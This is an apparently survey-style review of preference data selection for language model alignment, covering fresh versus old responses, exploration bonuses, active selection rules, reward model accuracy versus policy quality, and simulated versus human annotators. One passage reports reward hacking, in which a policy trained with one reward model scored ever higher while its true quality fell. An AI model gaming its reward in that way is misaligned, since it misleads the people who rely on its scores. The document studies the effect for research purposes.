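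*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2025) used no outside feedback after the initial DPO training. It used the policy's own implicit reward to derive preferences between fresh responses, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by more than 8% for every model tested. The method also corrected for response length and reused earlier data, so the fresh responses may explain only part of this gain.

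### When freshness matters little

The value of fresh responses depends on how much the policy has to change. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two artificial rewards for length. One favoured the shortest possible responses, which the starting model rarely wrote, and the other favoured responses of average length, which it wrote often.

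The policy generated between 64 and 256 responses at a time and trained on them in groups of 64. Every response came from the current policy when it generated 64, but the last group of 256 came from a policy three updates out of date. Fresher responses led to faster learning when the reward favoured short responses, but made no significant difference when it favoured average ones. The effect was larger when the starting model rarely generated responses like those used to fit the reward model. Fresher responses also helped a 1.4-billion-parameter model learn from more realistic preferences.

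Responses didn't have to be perfectly fresh. One method learned more from the same number of responses when it trained on each one twice, and another did about as well with eight updates per response as with one. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that slight shuffling is harmless. A practitioner could therefore collect labels in moderately large batches and still get much of the benefit of fresh responses.

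### Changing what the policy writes

Active selection only picks from existing responses, so it can't find a good answer that the policy almost never writes. An exploration bonus changes the training loss so that the policy writes unusual responses more often, regardless of which pairs the annotator sees.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that fresh responses alone are not always enough. In its example, only two responses are possible, and the starting model almost never gives the better one. Online DPO can then fail to find a good policy for as many as ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01.

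Their method, XPO, trains the policy to minimise

DPO loss + α · (sum of log π(y) over responses y from the starting model).

The second term lowers the probability of responses typical of the starting model, which leaves more probability for others. The DPO loss counteracts this when annotators dislike the unusual responses. If α is too small, the bonus has almost no effect, and if it is too large, the policy explores too much and makes too little use of what it has already learned.

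Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*, tested a similar bonus with a 400-million-parameter model as the annotator. They report that their method, SELM, raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 16.24 points for Zephyr-7B and 11.75 points for Llama-3-8B. They also ran the same rounds of training without the bonus, which shows how little of the gain it supplied:

| Training | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3-8B |
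|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.01% | 22.92% |
| Three rounds without the bonus | 22.19% | 33.17% |
| Three rounds with the bonus | 24.25% | 34.67% |

The bonus added 2.06 and 1.50 points, about an eighth of each model's total gain. After two rounds, both models scored slightly lower with the bonus than without it. Fresh responses don't account for all of the rest. Zephyr gained 7.4 points from an initial round of ordinary DPO on existing responses, and the later rounds added more labels and training. Each training pair in those later rounds was the best and worst of three responses, one new and two from the dataset.

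### Sampling pairs from two different distributions

The two responses in a pair can come from different distributions. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi, Zhou and Du (2024) sometimes draw one response from a distribution that exaggerates what the policy has learned since training began, and the other from one that partly undoes it. They construct both distributions by mixing the current and starting models' scores for each possible next word. The remaining pairs are ordinary on-policy samples.

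They compared this sampler with responses from the starting model and with ordinary on-policy responses. In each round, every method generated pairs for the same prompts, and the same reward model labelled them. That reward model also judged the trained policies against the starting model. The test win rates after three rounds were:

| Dataset | Starting model's responses | On-policy responses | New sampler |
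|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-RLHF | 73.3% | 78.3% | 80.7% |
| Iterative-Prompt | 79.0% | 83.5% | 84.4% |

The paper's headline gain on Safe-RLHF is 7.4 points, but 5.0 of them come from ordinary on-policy sampling and only 2.4 from the new sampler. On Iterative-Prompt, fresh responses add 4.5 points and the sampler adds 0.9, a gain that is small compared with the variation across three seeds. On Safe-RLHF, fresh responses had added only 0.6 points after the second round, perhaps because the policy hadn't yet moved far from the starting model.

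The paper also proves that its sampler can make training much faster. The proof defines error as the largest difference, across all pairs of responses, between the true reward gap and the policy's implicit one. If the learner samples uniformly from all possible responses, the error after T updates is at most 0.588^T, a bound that shrinks by a constant factor at each update (linear convergence). With the new sampler, the bound is 0.611^(2^T − 1), which is roughly squared at each update (quadratic convergence). After five updates, the two bounds are about 0.07 and 0.0000002.

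The speed-up comes from sampling pairs with wide reward gaps more often. DPO learns from errors in the predicted preference, and the logistic curve is flatter when the gap is wide. An error of 0.1 in the reward gap changes the predicted preference by about 2.5 percentage points for a tied pair, but by only about 2 points for a pair with a gap of 1. DPO therefore corrects wide-gap pairs more slowly unless they are sampled more often. The sampler compensates for this, so a single step size can remove nearly all of the error in every pair.

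This theory is little help in estimating how many labels the sampler saves. The proof assumes exact gradients, which would require the learner to already know how often people would choose each response. For noisy gradients, Shi and colleagues prove only that the sampler's error falls to a level proportional to the noise, and they don't establish how well uniform sampling would do. The theory also doesn't explain the benefit of fresh responses, because it treats both ordinary on-policy sampling and sampling from the starting model as uniform.

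### Separating the two causes

An experiment can separate freshness from selection by testing all four combinations of old or fresh responses with random or active choice. These invented win rates show how to read the result:

| | Random choice | Active choice |
|---|---|---|
| Old responses | 50% | 52% |
| Fresh responses | 58% | 59% |

Fresh responses add 8 points with random selection and 7 with active selection. Active selection adds 2 points with old responses and 1 with fresh ones. Oh and colleagues suggest that fresh responses are already good training data, which might explain the smaller gain. A paper that tested only random selection from old responses and active selection from fresh ones would report a gain of 9 points, and readers could easily credit all of it to the selection rule.

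The effect of selection is also harder to detect. If each win rate has a standard error of 1 point, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of 1.4 points. A gain of seven or eight points would then be clear, but a gain of one or two could easily be chance. Halving the standard errors would take four times as many runs, and a 1-point gain would still be uncertain.

All four versions need the same starting model, prompts, annotator, number of labels and amount of training. The old responses should come from the starting model. If other models wrote them, the experiment also measures the difference between those models and the policy. With old responses, the active rule should still update its uncertainty after each batch, so that only the candidates stay fixed.

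When the policy generates fresh responses during training, the measured effect of selection includes an indirect effect, because the chosen pairs change which candidates the policy generates next. Experimenters could estimate the direct effect by training another policy on random pairs from the active learner's candidates.

### Studies that test part of the design

*Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested three of the four combinations on Reddit summaries, using models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a reward model as the annotator. Online training with random pairs beat offline training at every size, and their active method, SEA, beat both. SEA needed a fifth to a half as many labels as random online training to reach the same win rates.

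SEA uses an ensemble of small reward networks to choose among the policy's fresh responses. It picks the response that one randomly chosen network scores highest, then pairs it with the response for which the networks' predictions of the winner vary most. But it also trains the policy on extra pairs labelled by the ensemble, so selection accounts for only part of its advantage. In a separate test on the smallest model, selection alone beat random choice, and adding the extra pairs improved the result further. The paper shows these differences only as curves.

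Other methods gained less when Liu and colleagues tested them with the same fresh responses and training system. The large-gap rule from Muldrew and colleagues clearly beat random choice on the smallest model but roughly matched it on the largest. XPO was slightly better than random online training on the smallest model and worse on the two larger ones. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, the large-gap rule produced quick gains at first but finished behind random choice, while XPO finished ahead. So even with equally fresh responses, the result depends on the model and the annotator.

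Several studies cover other parts of the design:

| Study | Old, random | Old, active | Fresh, random | Fresh, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | Only without training the policy | Yes | Yes |
| Asghari and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lin and colleagues | No | Yes, with a different rule | Yes | Yes |
| Kveton and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Oh and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes |

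None of these five studies tests all four combinations with a single selection rule. Liu and colleagues come closest with a version that chose pairs actively but never trained the policy. It used the learned reward model to pick the best of several responses from the starting model, and it stopped improving once the reward model had converged. Since the policy never changed, this doesn't show how well a policy would learn from actively chosen old responses. Testing that would require applying SEA's selection rule to a fixed pool of the starting model's responses and training the policy on the chosen pairs.

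## Does a more accurate reward model mean a better policy?

A more accurate reward model often does not produce a better policy, so a selection rule can beat random sampling on one measure and lose to it on the other. In the broadest test of both measures, selecting the most uncertain comparisons usually produced slightly better reward models than random sampling, but always worse policies. Selecting comparisons with a large difference in quality produced much better policies, as did a fixed pairing of two language models, which needed no selection rule and no labels.

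### The same prompts, two tests

Melikidze and colleagues ran this test in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Thirty language models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answered about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the 30 responses, and a large Qwen model labelled the pair by scoring both from 1 to 5 on qualities such as truthfulness. After every 64 prompts, the program updated an ensemble of 20 small reward networks. The networks' average prediction was each response's estimated reward, and their disagreement set the width of a confidence interval around it.

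The researchers then used each rule's pairs to train a new reward model and, separately, to train a policy with DPO. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. They tested the reward model on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), where the task is mostly to pick the one correct response out of four. They scored the policy by its average on four benchmarks, covering maths, instruction following, truthfulness and general requests (AlpacaEval 2).

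The table shows gains over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on the policy benchmarks and 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The quality gap is the average difference between the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected responses.

| Rule | Quality gap | Policy's gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
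| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS (new) | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB (new) | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen (fixed pairing) | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

InfoMax, which picks the pair with the most uncertain win probability, beat random sampling by 0.019 on the reward model but lost by 0.030 on the policy. The researchers treat differences below 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for policies as noise, so the reward model gain could be noise. When they repeated the comparison on three other collections of prompts, InfoMax produced better reward models than random sampling on two but worse policies on all three.

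The policies were trained with DPO, so none of them learned from the reward models in the last column. DeltaQwen's row therefore means only that its pairs suited DPO much better than they suited reward modelling, not that a poor reward model trained a good policy.

The active rules also had an advantage in tuning, because random sampling has no such settings to tune. Melikidze and colleagues searched a grid of 12 settings for each active rule and kept the best ones separately for reward models and policies, so a rule's two scores may come from different sets of pairs. When they reran DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the policies gained 0.114 and 0.101 on average, still more than twice the gain from random sampling. The reward models gained 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as with random sampling. DeltaUCB's reward model gain had fallen from 0.339, a drop of about five times the standard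 deviation between seeds, so the reruns may have used different settings. Either way, the active rules' lead is much better established for policies than for reward models.

### How the new rules choose

DRTS stands for double reversed Thompson sampling. It draws a plausible reward for every response from within its confidence interval and takes the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and takes the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB uses no random draws. It picks the pair with the highest possible win probability,

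σ(upper bound for one response − lower bound for the other),

which normally means pairing the response that has the highest upper bound with the one that has the lowest lower bound.

Suppose a prompt has four responses with these invented intervals for their rewards: A from 1.8 to 2.2, B from 1.7 to 2.1, C from −1.5 to 1.5, and D from −1.3 to −0.7. The rules would choose as follows:

| Rule | Pair | Reason |
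|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling | Usually A and B | Both could be the best response |
| InfoMax | C and D | The win probability could be anywhere from 31% to 94% |
| DRTS | Most often A and D | A is probably the best and D probably the worst |
| DeltaUCB | A and C | C could be the worst of all |

The actual datasets followed the same pattern. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB mostly compared strong responses from large, recent models. InfoMax tended to pick small, older models, whose response quality varied a lot from prompt to prompt. DRTS and DeltaUCB paired strong responses with weak ones.

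The size of the quality gap largely explains which policies did well. The three rules in the table with average gaps above 1.6 points gained 0.120 to 0.137, while the four with gaps below 1 point gained 0.046 or less. A baseline that had the judge score all 30 responses and paired the best with the worst had the largest gap, 3.32 points, but gained 0.111, less than any of those three rules. A larger gap doesn't seem to help beyond a certain size.

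DeltaQwen gets its gap by pairing responses from Qwen models with 0.6 and 32 billion parameters and assuming that the larger model's response is better. The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which proposes that a policy can learn from the difference between two responses even when neither is very good. In that paper, DPO on pairs from small models worked as well as DPO on a standard dataset whose preferred responses were much better. Training on preferred responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the policy's score on a maths benchmark by 5.5 points, although the Llama model scored lower than the policy on that benchmark.

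### Near-ties or large gaps

Near-tied pairs and pairs with large gaps are useful for different purposes. An accuracy test gives equal credit for every pair that a reward model ranks correctly. Once the model ranks the obvious pairs correctly, it can improve its score only on the close ones. This is the argument for rules like Zhao and Jun's, which query pairs whose winner is still in doubt.

A policy gains less from learning which of two similar responses is better, because writing the slightly worse one does little harm. Near-ties also make training noisier. At the start of DPO, every label has the same weight. With a true reward gap of 0.2, people choose the better response 55% of the time, so out of 100 labels, 55 move the policy toward the better response and 45 move it toward the worse one, a net of 10. With a gap of 3, people choose the better response 95% of the time, for a net of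 90.

The results in *ActiveUltraFeedback* support using pairs with large gaps for DPO, but not using near-ties for reward modelling. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB had the smallest gaps, and reward models trained on their pairs did worse than those trained on random pairs. These results don't rule out Zhao and Jun's approach, which isn't limited to strong responses. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that reward models mainly need variety. DeltaQwen's low score fits this explanation, because a reward model trained on responses from only two Qwen models may learn to recognise the larger one's style instead of quality.

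DRTS and DeltaUCB select for gaps in estimated quality rather than in the policy's implicit reward, so the poor results of Oh and colleagues' large-gap rule aren't evidence against them.

### What one-sixth of the data costs

The claim that one-sixth of the data is enough is based on policy performance. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed policies trained on 60,000 pairs from random sampling or the dueling-bandit rules. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs, or one-third fewer, to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

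For DPO, however, DeltaQwen did slightly better than DRTS without any labels. The large saving therefore isn't good evidence that uncertainty estimates help, since a fixed pairing with a large gap does just as well. Selection was more useful when the training method changed. Melikidze and colleagues also tested two alternatives to DPO, IPO and SimPO:

| Rule | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
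| Random sampling | 0.046 | 0.123 | 0.166 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.158 | 0.181 |
| DeltaQwen | 0.137 | 0.098 | 0.145 |

DeltaQwen fell behind random sampling when DPO was replaced with IPO or SimPO, while DRTS stayed ahead. But DRTS's lead shrank from 0.081 with DPO to 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO, where the standard deviation between seeds was also 0.015. Switching from DPO to SimPO improved the policies trained on random pairs by 0.120, more than changing the selection rule improved those trained with DPO. Most of both improvements came from AlpacaEval 2, where scores changed far more than on the other three benchmarks.

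The active rules also need all 30 responses per prompt, while random sampling needs only two. An active dataset of 10,000 prompts therefore requires 300,000 responses, compared with 120,000 for a random dataset of 60,000 prompts. Generating all 1.8 million responses in the study took about 600 GPU-hours, so the active dataset would take roughly 100 hours and the random one 40. Running the selection rule would add about 5 hours to the active total. Using about 65 extra GPU-hours to avoid 50,000 labels is worthwhile if people do the labelling, but not necessarily if a fast language model does.

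A smaller pool can reduce this overhead if its models differ enough in quality. DRTS gained 0.112 with all 30 models in this test, and 0.090 with only the five largest and five smallest. With the 15 largest, it gained 0.017, less than random pairs from the full pool did. A team that draws all its candidates from one strong policy could have the same problem, because few pairs would differ much in quality.

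### Equal accuracy, different choices

In RLHF, the policy trains on the reward model's scores, and the reward model's accuracy can be misleading. Accuracy measures how often the reward model ranks two responses correctly, but an error's effect on the policy depends on which responses it involves.

Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt equally often, and three reward models score them:

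| | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.98 |
| Response B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.97 |
| Response C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.96 |
| Response D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| True quality of the top choice | | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Models 1 and 2 are equally accurate. Model 1 swaps the two worst responses in its ranking, which doesn't affect the top-ranked response. Model 2 swaps the two best, so a policy that learns to write the top-ranked response ends up with a quality of 0.4, below its average of 0.45 before training.

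*R-Align* (2026) reports a similar case with real models. The reward models Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B had comparable accuracy on standard benchmarks, but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse even as its reward kept rising. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher scores without getting better. Oh and colleagues similarly saw win rates rise as general ability fell.

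Model 3 ranks every pair correctly but gives all four responses nearly the same score, perhaps because it gives low scores only to gibberish that the policy never writes. It would be ideal for best-of-N sampling, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. But the policy would learn slowly from such small differences in reward.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation with reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the responses a policy writes. They prove that the time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least on the order of

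(reward variance)^(−1/3).

The variance is 0.0725 for Model 1 and 0.000125 for Model 3, a ratio of 580, so the minimum time is about eight times as long with Model 3, and the actual delay could be longer. Proofs also show that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, and that the best reward model for one policy can be a poor one for another.

To test the theory, they treated an existing reward model as the true reward and used it to label training pairs for five new ones. They also altered the true reward to make a sixth model with perfect accuracy but low reward variance. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved significantly more slowly with the perfect model than with less accurate ones. Across the six models, the policy's true improvement after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's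 own responses. The correlation with accuracy is negative partly because the six include the perfect model, which was designed to produce slow improvement. An average of accuracy and variance predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy matters more as training continues, since a policy has more time to exploit a reward model's errors. In the same experiments, some less accurate reward models improved the policy faster than the true reward did for the first few passes, but the gains then levelled off sooner and could reverse. High variance isn't enough either. One public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested and produced the largest increase in its own scores, but true quality didn't rise as much because the model was inaccurate.

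### How well benchmarks predict the policy

A benchmark score is most informative when the test resembles how the reward model will be used. Malik and colleagues used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses.

The scores predicted much less about policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Malik and colleagues trained policies this way with 17 reward models. Low scores roughly predicted poor results, but suitable reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts, even if the reward model had a high score.

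Because of this plateau, most of the differences between the selection rules in *ActiveUltraFeedback* might disappear if their reward models were used to train policies with PPO. Adding each rule's gain to the starting score of 29.0 gives reward models scoring from 51.4 to 62.9, apart from DeltaQwen's at 39.0, and Malik and colleagues started from the same language model. Neither study tested this.

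Melikidze and colleagues also found that a reward model with a higher benchmark score can produce worse policies. A Skywork reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, compared with 0.744 for the Qwen model they used as a judge. But in early experiments, labeling pairs with the Skywork model led to significantly worse policies.

The best evidence from real users is more favourable to accuracy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used nine reward models to choose DPO training pairs from the same 128,000 responses. They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and collected 12,190 votes. Accuracy on human preferences was the best single predictor of a policy's ranking, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the rankings.

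The 0.77 correlation is imprecise because it comes from only nine reward models. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the correlation is the highest of many that the researchers compared. They also found that a reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted results better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. A selection rule that raises average accuracy by improving already strong categories might therefore do little for the policy.

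The source of the test pairs matters too. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained only on existing pairs was 76% accurate on similar pairs but 59% accurate on the policy's own responses. One trained only on the policy's responses was 63% accurate on the existing type of pair and 66% accurate on the policy's responses. A benchmark of existing pairs would favour the first model, although such models tended to train policies poorly. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the mismatch can grow during training because the policy moves towards responses that were rare or absent in the original data.

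### Two measures for robots

Robotics researchers have the same problem with alignment, the measure of how closely learned reward weights match the true ones. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, give an example in which a user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. Two estimates miss by the same amount in opposite directions. The table shows how much reward the robot loses when it plans with each estimate on two tasks:

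| Estimated weights (length, smoothness) | Alignment | Loss on task 1 | Loss on task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0 |

The two estimates have the same alignment, although one loses more than six times as much reward as the other on the first task. Measuring the robot's reward on that task would reveal the difference but would be misleading about the second task, where the order is reversed. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large even when alignment is very close to 1.

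In three simulated robot problems (navigation, driving and serving drinks), alignment had an average correlation of only 0.41 to 0.45 with the reward that the robot collected. Reward on one task correlated with reward on another at 0.44 for navigation, 0.48 for driving and 0.80 for serving drinks. These figures come from randomly drawn weights, many of them far from the user's true weights. A learning algorithm's estimates would cluster closer to the true weights, so the correlations could be different in an actual comparison of selection rules.

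For a robot that will do many jobs, the practical remedy is to measure reward on several tasks not used in training. This requires the true reward weights, which are known only for simulated users. With real people, researchers can measure how well the learned reward predicts new choices, but *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) notes that this indirect measure is more useful for comparing methods than for judging how well a robot will behave.

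## Would gains found with simulated annotators survive real people?

The gains from active selection would probably shrink with real people, but few studies have tested this directly. Many of the successes came from simulated annotators, which are programs that answer from a known reward function. Real people change their answers, struggle to choose between similar options and disagree with one another. When people compared a robot arm's shots, active queries still clearly beat random ones, but active queries had no advantage in a larger test on recorded answers from crowd workers.

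### Why simulated annotators can flatter active selection

A simulated annotator adds up the true reward of each option. It then either always picks the higher total or picks it with the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives. It can answer thousands of queries in seconds. Experimenters can also compare the learned reward with the true one, which they can't do with people. According to *PrefCLM* (2024), most research on training policies from preferences uses simulated annotators of this kind.

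Simulated annotators favour a learner that chooses its own queries. Their answers often come from the same formula that the learner fits, and the reward behind them never changes. The learner may also have the right noise level built in. Zhou and Biyik set their Kalman filter's allowance for noise at 0.07, to match the share of wrong labels they expected from their simulated annotators. The filter was sensitive to this setting. With a small allowance and a wide initial belief, its predictions improved for a few queries and then steadily got worse. A team working with real people wouldn't know the error rate in advance.

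Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator picks the better option 88% of the time when the reward gap is 2, and the majority of three answers is right 96% of the time. When the gap is 0.2, each answer is right only 55% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 270 answers to be right 95% of the time. A rule that selects pairs with small reward gaps therefore collects the noisiest labels.

People also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the gap, such as pressing the wrong button. Suppose an annotator answers at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed:

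| Reward gap | Correct without lapses | Correct with lapses | Information lost to lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 54.5% | 19% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 36% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 90% |

The last column shows the drop in Fisher information about the gap. Lapses hardly change the answers to near-ties, which were already nearly random, but they make errors on the easiest pair about eight times as common. A constant lapse rate is therefore not a reason to avoid close pairs.

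The gains are at risk if the learner doesn't allow for lapses. The binary search for a commuter's price, for example, needs only ten questions but treats every answer as correct. If she answers at random 10% of the time, all ten answers are right in only 60% of searches. In the other 40%, the search ends with an equally narrow interval in the wrong place. With a thousand random prices, a few wrong answers would stand out against the many correct ones around them.

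### Six imperfect annotators

To test methods on less ideal answers, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six simulated annotators. Five of them each change one thing about a perfect annotator:

| Annotator | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stoc | Picks according to the Bradley–Terry model |
| Mistake | Answers like Oracle, but reverses 10% of its answers |
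| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Calls the clips equally good if their rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives each step 90% of the weight of the step after it |

For Skip and Equal, the threshold is 10% of the current policy's average total reward over a clip of that length, so it rises as the policy improves. In a 50-step clip, Myopic gives the first step less than 1% of the last step's weight. Stoc's error rate depends on the scale of the rewards. If one 50-step clip has 0.1 more reward per step than another, their total rewards differ by 5, and Stoc picks the better clip 99% of the time.

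The two learning methods tested did fairly well with the simulated annotators Oracle, Skip and Equal, whose labels are correct. The methods often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc, and softening the labels to allow for errors helped only marginally.

Lee and colleagues then compared ways of selecting queries on Quadruped, the four-legged walking task. They used PEBBLE with budgets of 1,000 and 2,000 queries and ran each rule ten times. They tested uniform sampling, two uncertainty rules (ensemble disagreement and entropy), a coverage rule, and two hybrids that shortlisted queries by disagreement or entropy and then applied the coverage rule to the shortlist.

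The two uncertainty rules produced the best policies. The coverage rule did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to run, and adding coverage to the uncertainty rules didn't improve them.

Ten runs make this result fairly reliable for Quadruped, but it covers only one task, which was already known to favour uncertainty rules. In the original tests of PEBBLE, these rules beat random sampling on Quadruped but added nothing on two other walking and running tasks. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) nevertheless used disagreement in all its experiments because it had done best in this benchmark.

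The Equal annotator labeled more pairs "equally good" when an uncertainty rule chose them, yet those rules still trained better policies. One reason may be that this label is reliable, since it always means the two rewards differ by less than the threshold. A person who had to pick one of two such clips would answer almost at random.

### When the learner's assumptions are wrong

All six annotators have a fixed reward. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulated people whose preferences could change or take a form that the learner didn't expect. The simulations were inspired by studies in which people decide which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each simulated person weighed 3 to 15 features and made at most 50 comparisons.

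The study compared random queries with two active rules. One was BALD, which selects by information gain, and the other picked the pair closest to the learner's current decision boundary. For each setup, Keswani and colleagues simulated 50 people and measured how well the learner predicted their choices on 1,000 new comparisons. The results after a departure from the usual assumptions were:

| Departure | Active selection compared with random |
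|---|---|
| The person drops all but the most important of 5 features after 10 answers | BALD regains the lead within about 10 answers, but the boundary rule takes longer |
| The same change, but with 10 features and after 20 or 30 answers | Both active rules do about the same or worse for the rest of the test |
| The person follows if-then rules, but the learner fits a weighted sum | BALD leads slightly with many features, and both rules are level or worse with few |
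| The person uses features that the learner can't see | The lead shrinks as more features are missing |
| Random noise affects the final choice | BALD stays ahead even with heavy noise, but the boundary rule loses its lead |
| The person's weights vary from one answer to the next | Almost no advantage for either rule |

Both active rules were ahead of random sampling before preferences changed. Afterwards, they kept choosing queries based on answers that no longer applied, while random queries didn't depend on those answers.

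The last two rows show that the type of noise matters as well as the amount. If noise affects only the final choice, a learner can get a clearer answer by making the two patients differ more. If the weights vary, doubling every difference between the patients doubles the noise along with the average gap in priority, so the answer is no clearer. This may be why active selection gained so little in that case.

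### How real people answer

People sometimes change their answers when they see the same question again. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked 404 people to choose which patient should get a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, with 60 comparisons per session. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had earlier repeated kidney questions over up to ten sessions, and answers to some of them varied 10 to 18% of the time.

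Participants changed their answers more often when more features favoured each patient, and when a model of their other choices gave the two patients similar ratings. Everyone got the same repeated questions, so these weren't chosen to be close calls for each participant. An active rule that selects close calls could get even less consistent answers.

Preferences also drifted. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session, and a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. The correlation was weak (−0.12), but some people changed much more than others. Individually trained models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable. The models for the less stable group also tended to get worse as participants answered more questions after training.

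Others relied on fewer features in later sessions, like the simulated people who switched to a single feature. Mental fatigue could explain this, but so could a clearer idea of what matters. A learner should ignore the effects of fatigue but follow a considered change of mind. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that we can't tell the reason for such a change from choices alone.

Combining answers from several people can also make disagreement look like indifference. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer short responses and 40% prefer long ones, each with a reward gap of 2. Every annotator has a clear preference, but together they pick the short response only 58% of the time, as a single annotator with a gap of 0.3 would. A learner that assumes a single reward will treat the pair as a near-tie, and an entropy rule will keep selecting pairs like it.

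*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one remedy, which is to give each annotator j a separate reliability β_j, so that the probability of choosing the better option is σ(β_j × gap). With a gap of 2, an annotator with β = 1 is right 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.25 is right 62% of the time. The learner can then choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. But a reliability score only identifies careless annotators, so it doesn't help when careful ones want opposite things.

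### Tests with people's answers

Ensemble disagreement may select pairs that people find hard to judge. *CLARIFY* (2025) used a simulated annotator that skipped pairs of robot clips with similar total rewards. On four tasks, the annotator could answer only 13 to 32% of the pairs chosen by disagreement, compared with 36 to 50% of those used by a plain reward model without that rule. Selecting by disagreement still led to better policies than the plain model on all nine tasks in the main experiment, so, as with the Equal annotator, the hard pairs didn't cancel out its benefit.

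Real people, however, answered some of the hard pairs wrongly instead of skipping them. The table shows results from a walking task with 100 human labels in each of three runs. CLARIFY's rule favours pairs that annotators can probably tell apart.

| Selection rule | Pairs answered | Answers that matched the true reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 53% | 67% | 266 |
| CLARIFY | 63% | 87% | 421 |

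The simulated annotator made no mistakes on the pairs it answered, while people got a third of the pairs selected by the disagreement rule wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about simulations that let annotators skip hard questions but never make mistakes. But the evidence is limited because the labellers were the paper's own authors and there was no comparison with random queries.

Choosing only the clearest pairs doesn't solve the problem either. When *CLARIFY* tested this with simulated answers, success fell from 78% to 61% on one task and from 68% to 49% on another, probably because the chosen pairs were too similar. *SENIOR* (2025) also favours pairs that are easy to compare, by choosing clips with visibly different movements.

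When Zhou and Biyik switched from simulated answers to those of crowd workers, the gains from active queries disappeared, and none of their reward models predicted the answers well. They suspect that the workers disagreed with one another, while the models assumed a single set of preferences. If so, active selection might still help with answers from one person.

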